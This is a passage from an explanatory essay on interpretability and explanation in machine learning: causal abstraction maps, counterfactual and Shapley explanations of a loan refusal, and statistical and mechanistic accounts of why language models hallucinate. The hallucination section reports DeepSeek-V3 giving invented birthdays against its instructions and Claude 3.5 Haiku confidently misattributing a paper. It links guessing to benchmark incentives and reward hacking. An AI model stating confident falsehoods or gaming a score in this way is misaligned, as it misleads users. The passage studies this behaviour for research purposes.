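The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so they also tried to train one. In their first task, a small network received two pairs of number lists and had to answer "true" if the lists were equal within both pairs or within neither. With rotations, which are linear maps, the match with two plausible algorithms was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With a flexible non-linear map, the match was almost perfect in every layer. The most flexible maps also reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random parameters.

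A third algorithm, which copies the first list and works out the answer from there, did not match in practice and stayed at about 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was still not powerful enough.

They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the name-completion task from the study of GPT-2 small. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the first or the second of the two names appears again. Only the two largest models learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size. The match was perfect for models with random parameters and somewhat worse for the two smallest models after training.

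These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network already gives the right answers. A model with random parameters cannot complete the sentence, so the algorithm has nothing to explain. But the model's activations still contain information about which name appeared twice, and a powerful map can extract that information to produce the required output.

### Which maps to allow

In these experiments, researchers set activations directly, much as Woodward's definition of an intervention requires, and the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The output therefore depends on those activations. But if researchers may use any map from activations to the algorithm's variables, they can treat almost any pattern of activations as a variable. This resembles Roski's objection that if we may suppose anything at all, whether Robin is a criminal depends on the price of tea. Passing a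 causal test therefore explains little unless researchers limit which maps they allow.

Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps for researchers who have reason to believe that the network stores the relevant information linearly. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible non-linear maps were almost perfect from the start. This suggests that the linear results better reflect what the model has learned. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they too may compute part of the answer.

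Geiger and colleagues resist a general rule. They worry that requiring linear maps could hide real structure, and want to treat each way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis to test. But accuracy alone isn't enough to decide which maps to allow, because linear maps are a special case of reversible maps, and the best reversible map will always do at least as well as the best linear one.

The evidence on whether networks use non-linear representations is mixed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols store them in a clearly non-linear way, but that nobody had yet found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. It cites research showing that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle as evidence of linear features with more than one dimension, whereas Sutter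 and colleagues cite the same arrangement as an example of a non-linear representation.

Researchers who can't assume linearity could weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, as others have tried to do for probes, but there is no agreed way to trade one off against the other. Testing the map on new cases is more promising. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. In the addition example, we could fit the map using some of the digits and test it on the rest. A map that had only memorized what to do for each input would probably fail.

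These restrictions may rule out the most artificial matches, but they don't guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues matched variables to particular neurons, which is stricter than allowing any rotation, but several algorithms still passed.

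## A counterfactual case: why a loan was refused

Researchers need access to a network's internals to swap its activations or remove its attention heads. Loan applicants have no such access to the lender's model, and might have little use for it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, suggest telling them instead what would have led to a different decision. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it refused her because her income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan if her income had been £45,000. The three think this can help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time.

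### The nearest change that would have led to approval

They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model gave a certain output because some of its inputs had certain values, and that the output would have been different if those inputs had had certain other values and the rest had stayed the same. Many such statements are true of any decision, and ideally we want one in which the inputs change as little as possible.

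To find it, let x be the actual input, f the model, y′ the output we want and d(x, x′) the distance between x and a changed input x′. We then look for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ:  λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and the second penalizes moving away from the actual input. In practice we solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to y′. This is much like training a network, except that we adjust the input and keep the parameters fixed.

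Suppose a lender's model computes

score = 2 × income + savings

and approves anyone with a score of 10 or more. An applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 2 scores 8, so the model refuses her. Let us measure distance by adding up the sizes of the changes. With λ = 1, the best x′ has an income of 3.875 and a score of 9.75. With λ = 10, it has an income of 3.9875 and a score of 9.975. As λ grows, the income approaches 4 and the score approaches 10.

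Savings of 4 would also have been enough, since 6 + 4 = 10. Whether this is nearer than an income of 4 depends on the distance function. The change in savings is larger, but savings may vary more from person to person. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of its values from their median. If this deviation is 1 for income and 4 for savings, the change in income counts as 1 and the change in savings as 0.5. If we add up the squares of the raw changes instead, the nearest solution is an income of 3.8 with savings of 2.4, because squaring favours several small changes over one large one.

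The choice of distance mattered just as much in a small network that Wachter and colleagues trained to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With squared distances, the nearest counterfactual with an average prediction was a white student with an exam score of 28.9 and a grade average of 5.3, far outside the normal range. With the recommended distance, it was a white student with an exam score of 33.5 and the same grade average of 3.3.

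The statements about an income of 4 and savings of 4 are both true, so they don't compete. But neither describes how the model reaches its decision. A second model might approve anyone whose income is at least 4 or whose savings are at least 4. It would refuse the same applicant, and both statements would be true of it too. But it would approve someone with an income of 1 and savings of 4, whom the first model refuses with a score of 6.

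Wachter and colleagues accept this limit. They say that counterfactuals describe how a decision depends on external facts, whereas other explanations try to convey the algorithm's internal state or logic. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) goes further, arguing that explanations of single decisions give no tangible information about a model's decision function unless we also know that the function is simple or that the explanation holds for similar inputs. This seems too strong for counterfactuals, which do tell us the model's output for a second input, though not for any others without further assumptions.

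Counterfactual explanations also fit awkwardly with Reutlinger's version of monism, which requires an explanation to include generalizations that help to entail the outcome. The lender's formula would be such a generalization, but the applicant never sees it. If the statement about income still explains the refusal to her, an explanation can show what the refusal depended on without giving her enough information to derive it.

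### Dividing up the score

Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. The best-known method uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for games with several players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied it to machine learning under the name SHAP. The paper showed that six existing methods represent a prediction as a sum of contributions, and that game-theoretic results single out one solution for this whole class.

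To compute Shapley values, we can compare the applicant with a reference applicant. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and the others have the reference's values. With d features, the Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain j. In other words, we switch the features from the reference's values to the applicant's one at a time, in every possible order, and average the difference that each feature makes.

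Suppose the reference applicant has an income of 5 and savings of 4.

| Income | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (reference) | 4 (reference) | 14 |
| 3 (applicant) | 4 (reference) | 10 |
| 5 (reference) | 2 (applicant) | 12 |
| 3 (applicant) | 2 (applicant) | 8 |

Switching income lowers the score by 4 whether we switch it first (from 14 to 10) or second (from 12 to 8), so income contributes −4. By the same method, savings contribute −2. The contributions always add up to the difference between the two outputs, which here is 8 − 14 = −6.

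Unlike the counterfactuals, the attribution shows that income accounts for twice as much of the gap as savings, but it doesn't show what would have been enough for approval. It explains why the applicant scored 8 rather than 14, and the contributions depend on the reference. Compared with someone who has an income of 5 and no savings, and who scores 10, the applicant's income still contributes −4 but her savings contribute +2.

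We can bring the two methods closer by using counterfactuals as the references, as *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) does. When the reference is an income of 4 and savings of 2, income contributes −2 and savings contribute nothing. When it is an income of 3 and savings of 4, income contributes nothing and savings contribute −2. The average is −1 for each feature, so income no longer matters more than savings. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that Shapley values are equivalent to a measure of how often each feature changes across a set of counterfactuals, but only if the counterfactuals meet certain conditions.

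### When either of two features is enough

The methods differ more sharply if a lender approves anyone who owns a home (A) or has a guarantor (B), and an applicant has both. Removing either one alone would not change the decision, so the nearest counterfactual is that the lender would have refused her if she had had neither.

For the Shapley values, take as the baseline someone with neither, and write 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Whichever feature we switch first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each feature is first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of

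½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

The attribution gives each feature half the credit, even though removing either one alone would make no difference. The case resembles two rocks hitting a window together, either of which would have broken it. Language models with backup heads raise a similar problem.

This approval and the earlier refusal are mirror images under formal definitions of explanation. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes abductive from contrastive explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose actual values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a set of features that we could change to get a different output. Either set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would do.

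The approval has two abductive explanations, {A} and {B}, but its only contrastive explanation is {A, B}. The refusal has two contrastive explanations, income and savings. Neither feature alone guarantees a refusal, because enough of one can make up for a lack of the other, so the refusal's only abductive explanation contains both. For the same model and applicant, whether we should cite one feature or two therefore depends on which kind of explanation we want.

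*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes the difference in terms of causes. A feature's value is a but-for cause if changing it alone changes the output. It is an actual cause if changing it would change the output under some setting of the other features. Home ownership is not a but-for cause of the approval, but it is an actual cause, because the approval would have depended on it if the applicant had had no guarantor. Woodward and Hitchcock treat the two rocks similarly. The Shapley values do reflect a kind of counterfactual dependence if we may change the other feature first.

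### What the unifying frameworks leave open

Mothilal and colleagues use this idea to unify the two methods. They define necessity as the proportion of contexts in which a feature's value is a cause of the output, and sufficiency as the proportion in which fixing that value produces the output. The contexts are mostly different settings of the other features. In their view, counterfactual methods assess necessity, while Shapley values and LIME mainly estimate sufficiency. All of these methods test whether a feature causes the output, but researchers still have to choose the contexts, and different choices lead to different methods. In practice, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient.

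Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, use different definitions. Let c be a factor, which can be any condition on the data, and let z be a case drawn from a chosen population. Then

- sufficiency of c for the output y = P(f(z) = y | c holds)
- necessity of c for the output y = P(c holds | f(z) = y)

Watson and colleagues prove that, for models with yes-or-no outputs, the function v in the Shapley formula measures sufficiency. In their framework, a counterfactual explanation is the smallest change sufficient for the opposite output. Mothilal and colleagues instead treat counterfactuals as a matter of necessity. The two views are compatible, because if savings stay at 2, an income of 3 is necessary for the refusal in the sense that an income of 4 is sufficient for approval. But "necessity" means different things in the two frameworks.

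Watson and colleagues leave open the population, the factors to consider and how to rank them. Suppose that half of all applicants own a home and half have a guarantor, independently of each other. The second lender approves 75% of applicants, and two thirds of those approved own a home, so the necessity of home ownership for approval is 67%. If instead 10% own a home and 90% have a guarantor, the lender approves 91% and the necessity of home ownership falls to 11%, although the model hasn't changed.

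*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 methods work by simulating the removal of features. It connects this with psychological research on subtractive counterfactual reasoning, in which people imagine a situation with something taken away. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they explain and how they summarize the results. Combining these choices in other ways produced more than 60 new methods.

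The last two of these choices are enough to change our results. The first lender's model approves the first three combinations in the table and refuses only the last, so if we explain its decision instead of its score, income and savings contribute −½ each instead of −4 and −2. For the second lender, each feature has an influence of 0 if we remove one feature at a time from the actual applicant and 1 if we add one at a time to the baseline. The Shapley value of each feature is halfway between, at ½.

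Another framework treats explanations as approximations. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show that eight methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, all look for a simple model g that best matches f near the input x₀:

g* = argmin over g of E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

Here ξ is a random change to the input, and ℓ measures how badly g matches f after that change. The methods differ in ℓ and in ξ, which defines the neighbourhood around x₀.

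The first lender's score is a weighted sum, so a linear g can match it exactly with weights of 2 and 1. But the decision jumps from refusal to approval at a score of 10. The best g gives income and savings no weight in a neighbourhood small enough that the lender refuses everyone in it, and it can give both a positive weight in a larger neighbourhood that includes some approvals. Han and colleagues prove more generally that if no simple model can match f everywhere, an explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood will be inaccurate in some other.

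More recent frameworks are broader. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that attribute a model's output to input features, training examples or internal components. It finds the same three techniques in each group: changing something and observing the effect, computing gradients (how fast the output changes when something else changes slightly), and fitting a linear approximation. For example, researchers have computed Shapley values for input features, training examples and neurons. The unification doesn't settle what to attribute the output to or which technique to use. The paper also notes that methods of all three types compute gradients for different purposes.

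*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) derives five types of counterfactual from different sets of axioms, and sorts them into necessary and sufficient reasons. Sufficient reasons always exist, though there can be very many of them, but necessary reasons sometimes don't, so the choice of axioms affects whether a decision has an explanation at all. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, describes methods by the steps that turn information about data, models and outputs into an explanation for a particular audience. The framework covers almost any method, but Zhong warns that fitting an explanation into it "does not establish that a mapped explanation is faithful or understood".

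### Is a shared form a shared criterion?

Something can have the same mathematical form as an explanation without being one. Shapley values can divide a taxi fare fairly among three passengers, but the division doesn't explain the fare. Wachter and colleagues point out that their optimization problem is essentially the one researchers solve to find a tiny change to a picture that makes a network mislabel it. Such a change is often barely visible, and few people would accept a list of altered pixels as an explanation of the original label. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) avoids such changes by searching among the images that a generative model can produce, and then measures which descriptive features have changed.

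The forms are not necessary either. Han and colleagues list six popular methods that don't fit their framework, and Covert and colleagues say that many methods don't rely on removing features. Both groups define a family of methods without claiming that methods outside it fail to explain.

Watson and colleagues make a bolder claim, calling necessity and sufficiency "the building blocks of all successful explanations". *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) likewise says that a convincing explanation should always satisfy both. But this requirement is too strict if an explanation must satisfy both completely, since Mothilal and colleagues concede that such explanations are rare in practice. If some degree of each is enough, the requirement is too weak, because almost anything qualifies. Suppose a lender refuses 60% of applicants regardless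 of the day of the week they were born. Being born on a Thursday is then 60% sufficient for a refusal and about 14% necessary.

A higher threshold would exclude Thursdays, but not every irrelevant factor. If every boat owner has an income above 5, owning a boat is 100% sufficient for approval by the first lender, although the model has no information about boats. Watson and colleagues allow factors from outside the model's inputs, and they deliberately allow non-causal readings of necessity and sufficiency. Owning a boat would then be a pseudo-explanation, like the date in Moore's law.

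The choices that a framework leaves open can decide whether an explanation shows what the model depends on. Suppose a third lender approves all homeowners and ignores guarantors. Half of its applicants own a home, and exactly the same people have a guarantor. We want the Shapley values for an applicant with both, and there are two common ways to remove a feature:

- We can draw its value at random from all applicants. If we know only that she has a guarantor, the chance of approval is still ½. Home ownership gets ½ and the guarantor gets 0.
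- We can draw its value from applicants who match her on the features that we keep. Everyone with a guarantor owns a home, so the chance of approval rises to 1 once we know she has one. Each feature gets ¼.

Both methods use the same formula, but the second gives half the credit to a feature the model ignores. Covert and colleagues prefer the second method because, they argue, it is the only one consistent with the axioms of probability, and it lets us interpret the results as the information each feature carries. That is worth knowing, but it explains how well we can predict the model's output, not what the model used to produce it.

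So a shared form is not a shared criterion, although most of these methods compare the model's output for the actual input with its output for other inputs. If researchers change the inputs directly, a feature that never affects the output gets no credit. This restriction comes from requiring dependence on the model rather than from the formula.

### The model and the applicant's world

We can easily change the model's income input from 3 to 4 and leave savings at 2, which comes close to Woodward's ideal of an intervention. It is much harder for the applicant to raise her income without affecting anything else. If she saved half of any increase and her next application included those savings, an income of 3.8 would be enough, because her savings would rise to 2.4.

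Wachter and colleagues deliberately treat the features as independent. One of their aims is to help people check their data for errors, and correcting an income that the lender mistakenly recorded as 3 instead of 4 wouldn't change the applicant's savings. They also think it is very difficult to build an accurate causal model of people's circumstances and explain it to them.

Watson and colleagues compared the two approaches on German credit data, assuming they knew how the features affect one another. In their example, a model rejected a 23-year-old man's loan application. When they treated the features as independent, the suggested changes included a shorter loan, or being 65 and owning a home. When they let each change affect other features, as it would in his life, the suggestions for the same model included being 24 or renting a home.

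Attributions raise the same issue. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most of them don't show how a prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature, unless we make assumptions about how the data arose, and researchers rarely state those assumptions.

An explanation can also be true of a model that is wrong about the world. Wachter and colleagues imagine someone who trusts people more if they are Capricorns. If a lender's model similarly favored Capricorns, "you would have got the loan if you had been a Capricorn" could correctly explain a refusal, even though star signs have nothing to do with repaying loans.

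The law student can't act on the fact that the network would have predicted better grades if he had been white. But this counterfactual shows that the prediction depended on his race, which may give him grounds to contest the prediction. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race made no difference. Similarly, the first applicant's explanation states that an income of 4 would have been enough but doesn't mention her savings, which also count towards her score.

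## A statistical case: why language models state false facts

A refused applicant wants to know the reason for a single decision, but researchers may also want to know why a whole class of models keeps making the same kind of mistake. Language models, for example, often state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In May 2025, someone asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai three times, each time requesting an answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to introduce an explanation that doesn't refer to the inside of any network.

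### What makes an explanation statistical

In Rice and Rohwer's list, a statistical explanation relies on a statistical law and on features of a population, which might consist of people, sentences or trained models. It does not trace the steps that lead to a particular outcome.

Valentino and Freitas (2022), in *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*, compare two accounts of how statistics can explain. Hempel thought that the law and the particular conditions must make the outcome highly probable. Wesley Salmon required instead that the facts we cite be statistically relevant, meaning that they raise the outcome's probability. In Salmon's example, John Jones regularly takes birth control pills and does not get pregnant. Hempel's account lets us cite the pills, since men who take them never get pregnant. But among men the pills make no difference:

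P(pregnant | man who takes the pills) = P(pregnant | man) = 0

A similar comparison helps separate a statistical explanation from a correlation. Suppose language models get more birthdays wrong for people with hyphenated surnames. If the difference disappears when we compare people whose birthdays appear equally often in the training text, hyphens only correlate with the errors, and the rarity of the birthdays may explain them. To be more confident, we would have to change how often the birthdays appear and see whether the errors change too.

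### From recognizing true statements to producing them

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict a large body of text. Developers then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant, which is called post-training. Kalai and colleagues begin with base models, which have only been pretrained. They assume that the pretraining text contains no errors, to show that hallucinations don't come only from copying people's mistakes.

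They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The model's error rate is the total probability it gives to statements in E. They then compare producing statements with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Half the test statements come from the same distribution as the training text, and the other half are errors chosen at random.

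Any base model can do this second task if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Let m be the proportion of test statements that we misclassify this way. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and the total probability that those statements have in the training distribution.

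Suppose the text consists of birthday statements about 100 people, all equally common. There are 100 valid statements and 100 × 364 = 36,400 errors. The model has learned 80 of the birthdays, and for each of the other 20 people it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each of these dates gets 1/36,500, just below the cut-off of 1/36,400, so we classify them all as errors, including the 20 true ones. Valid statements make up half of the test, so m is half of 20%, or 10%. The model gives the 80 birthdays it has learned a total probability of 80%, which is correct, so δ is 0. The error rate must therefore be at least

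2 × 10% − 100/36,400 ≈ 19.7%

and in fact it is 20% × 364/365, or about 19.9%. The model gives 20% of its probability to people whose birthdays it hasn't learned, and nearly all the statements it can make about them are false.

A model could avoid these errors by producing only the 80 birthdays it has learned. But it would give them a total probability of 100% instead of 80%, so δ would be 20 percentage points and the formula would no longer require any errors. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, describes a more extreme case in which a model always outputs "I don't know". That model never states a falsehood, but its δ is close to 1.

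The argument therefore relies on δ being small. Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect this after pretraining. Pretraining minimizes a loss that is high when the model gives the training text a low probability, and δ is the size of the slope of that loss as we scale the probabilities of all the statements above the cut-off up or down together. Unless δ is zero, some rescaling would reduce the loss, so training should bring δ to zero. They also cite evidence that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

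This is a weak kind of calibration, since even a model that gave every statement the same probability would have it. A model also doesn't have to be calibrated in this way. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could look up a fixed set of questions in a database, do arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise reply "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, so they consider hallucination inevitable only for base models.

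### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues next estimate how much a model will fail to learn. They assume that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays then doesn't help a model predict the next person's. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts such facts with systematic ones, whose truth follows from underlying rules.

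The estimate uses the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. Suppose the data contain ten mentions of birthdays: five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's and one each of two other people's. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%. Alan Turing showed that this figure estimates the probability that the next example will be a fact that hasn't appeared before. The model may well reproduce the two birthdays that appear once, but they are counted because they indicate how many others are missing from the data.

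For a singleton rate s, N training examples and at least w wrong answers to every question, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

They summarize this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is a fair approximation only for very large datasets. With w = 364 and δ = 0, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 18.9% for a billion examples and 7.7% for a million, but the formula gives no positive lower bound for ten thousand.

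An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), gave a similar bound but did not account for questions or the answer "I don't know". This left open whether adding many "I don't know" answers to the training text could prevent hallucinations. The newer theorem shows that a calibrated base model would hallucinate even then.

The theorem applies to any model fitted to the distribution of a text, whether or not the model has neurons or attention or predicts one word at a time. Part of its interest, as with renormalization in physics, is that it shows which details don't matter. But a lower bound supports only half of the counterfactual dependence we might want. It implies that a high enough singleton rate would force a model to make more errors, but not that a lower rate would lead to fewer, because a model can always do worse than the minimum. Kalai and colleagues also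 prove that some calibrated model has an error rate barely above the singleton rate, but they don't prove that real models achieve this.

Simulations support the other half. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns varied the proportion of facts that appeared only once, and hallucination rose from almost zero, roughly in line with that proportion. They also gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. This made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations, as we would expect if a larger δ allows fewer hallucinations. Because they changed both factors directly, their results are more than correlations, though they come from a simplified setting. In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, describes his work with Kalai as "entirely theoretical".

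### Invented references and the incentive to guess

The singleton rate doesn't account for wrong references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that books and articles usually appear many times in the training text, on web pages, in CVs and in other articles' references. Their singleton rate should therefore be low, yet language models are notorious for getting references wrong. These errors are consistent with the theorem, which only gives a lower bound, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be worse than databases at storing titles. But the theorem explains fewer hallucinations than its birthday example might suggest.

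*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) offers a rival account based on limited memory rather than missing data. It argues that models will confidently accept some falsehoods even if there are finitely many facts and every statement missing from the training data counts as false. This account could apply to references that a model has seen many times. *Innovation* (2026) objects that one form of the earlier bound no longer guarantees any errors once the training data are large enough. It proves instead that any model that gives probability to statements outside its training data must hallucinate at a comparable rate.

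Post-training reduces hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues have a separate explanation for why some remains. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, which is better than zero. Of the ten popular tests they examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. They recommend penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing has a positive expected score only when the probability of being right is above t. For example, with a nine-point penalty, answering is worthwhile only with more than 90% confidence.

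The *Nature* version adds an experiment with four leading models and 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also correct answers, which fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the question stated that abstaining would earn half a point, the same method raised Gemini's score, rescaled so that an error loses one point, from 0.46 to 0.55. A developer who chooses models by accuracy would therefore reject a method that makes them more reliable. The experiment doesn't establish that selecting for accuracy is why the models people use still hallucinate. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues' 2025 analysis names both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes but doesn't separate them empirically.

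Better incentives may not be enough either. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes calibration from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model is 75% confident in every answer and right 75% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers to withhold. In a simulation of a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25%, reducing the rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. Whether a model can avoid a particular hallucination therefore depends partly on what information it has about its own knowledge.

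### A familiar name and a default refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for this information inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They approximated its MLP layers with 30 million features, most inactive at any one time. For a given prompt, they traced how the features affect one another and the output. They then tested the resulting hypotheses by changing the features' activity in the original model.

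Lindsey and colleagues tested Haiku with a prompt about the sport played by Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. When Haiku continued the text, as a base model would, it wrote that he played pickleball. When a user asked the question in a conversation, Haiku replied with an apology and wrote that it could find no record of him. They traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which are active by default in conversations. Features for unfamiliar names make them more active. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

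When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features for Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they inhibited these features for Jordan, the model sometimes expressed uncertainty instead of answering.

The same mechanism can fail without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. For Karpathy, several of the features for known people and known answers were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers inhibited the features for known people and answers strongly enough, Haiku refused to answer about Karpathy too.

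Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of this mechanism. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku refuse to answer about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. They also say their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they report are its successes.

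### Two questions about hallucination

Kalai and colleagues explain why we should expect base models to state falsehoods, and give a lower bound on how often. Lindsey and colleagues explain why one assistant gave a false answer about Karpathy instead of refusing. The two explanations also concern different stages of training, since the bound applies to models before post-training, while the assistant's default refusal comes mainly from post-training.

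If someone traced every hallucination in Haiku to particular features, we would know how each one came about, but not why models with quite different features make similar mistakes. The theorem helps explain this because it refers only to the data and what pretraining optimizes. It also implies that any other calibrated model must make such errors, which we could not learn from a summary of the models we have examined. This answers the objection that a statistical regularity is just a summary of many individual mechanisms.

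The theorem cannot explain why Haiku answered about Karpathy but not about Batson. It helps a little with single errors. If DeepSeek-V3 was guessing Kalai's birthday, it had a 364/365 chance of being wrong, which is high enough to meet Hempel's requirement of high probability. This explains why the date was wrong, but not why the model gave a date at all when its instructions were to give one only if it knew.

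So neither explanation makes the other redundant, but they can inform each other. If familiar names suppress refusals, an assistant should hallucinate more often about obscure facts about famous people than about equally obscure facts about unknown people. The singleton rate gives no reason to expect this difference, because it counts facts regardless of whom they are about. An experiment that varied the person's fame while holding the fact's rarity constant would show how much of the problem the mechanism accounts for.

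### When information is readable but unused

Researchers also use statistics to study the inside of networks. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model's activations help predict whether its answers are accurate. One way to find such information is probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to predict a property from the activations. The classifier's accuracy measures how closely the activations and the property are associated across many examples.

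A probe can be accurate because it has learned the task itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with control tasks. To test whether activations contain parts of speech, for example, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. The tags mean nothing, so the probe has to memorize them. Hewitt and Liang defined

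selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe scored 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random tags, its selectivity would be only five percentage points, and the 97% would be weak evidence that the network represents parts of speech. They found that popular probes of ELMo, an early language model, had low selectivity. They also found that probes of the first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but probes of the second layer were much more selective, so accuracy alone was a poor guide to which layer better represents parts of speech.

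High selectivity still doesn't show that the network uses the information. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether the language model BERT uses the properties that probes find, with a method they called amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the directions in the activations that the probe relied on, and repeated this until linear probes could no longer find the property. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions instead. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much removing that property harmed the predictions.

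This method has its own weakness, because removing one property can damage others correlated with it. More recent studies often look for a readable property and then change it. Lindsey and colleagues report that Javier Ferrando and colleagues found features for known and unknown people and things, and showed by intervening that these features affect whether a model treats a question as one it can answer. Lindsey and colleagues' own experiments on Haiku follow the same pattern. More powerful tools have also made controls more necessary, since Sutter and colleagues' most flexible maps could extract information even from untrained networks.

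A probe result alone does not explain a model's behaviour. Suppose a probe predicts hallucinations from Haiku's activations with 90% accuracy. The activations are then statistically relevant to the errors, which would be enough to explain them on Salmon's account, as Valentino and Freitas describe it. But the errors might stay the same if we removed whatever the probe detects. Statistical relevance is too weak a test because we need to know whether the errors depend on what the probe detects. Miao and Kearns provide evidence of such dependence for the singleton rate, as do Lindsey and colleagues for the known-answer features.

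Probe results can still help us choose between explanations. If a selective probe shows that a model's activations distinguish facts the model has learned from those it hasn't, we can reject the explanation that it hallucinates because it lacks this information, and ask why it doesn't use it. We can also try to explain the probe's accuracy, perhaps by the model's training.

### Does the singleton bound count as interpretability?

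Kalai and colleagues prove facts about training and never examine a network's parts, so some researchers would not count their work as interpretability. It is not mechanistic interpretability by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, which requires step-by-step causal explanations of a particular network. Others use "interpretability" for any attempt to explain what neural networks do, which would include the bound.

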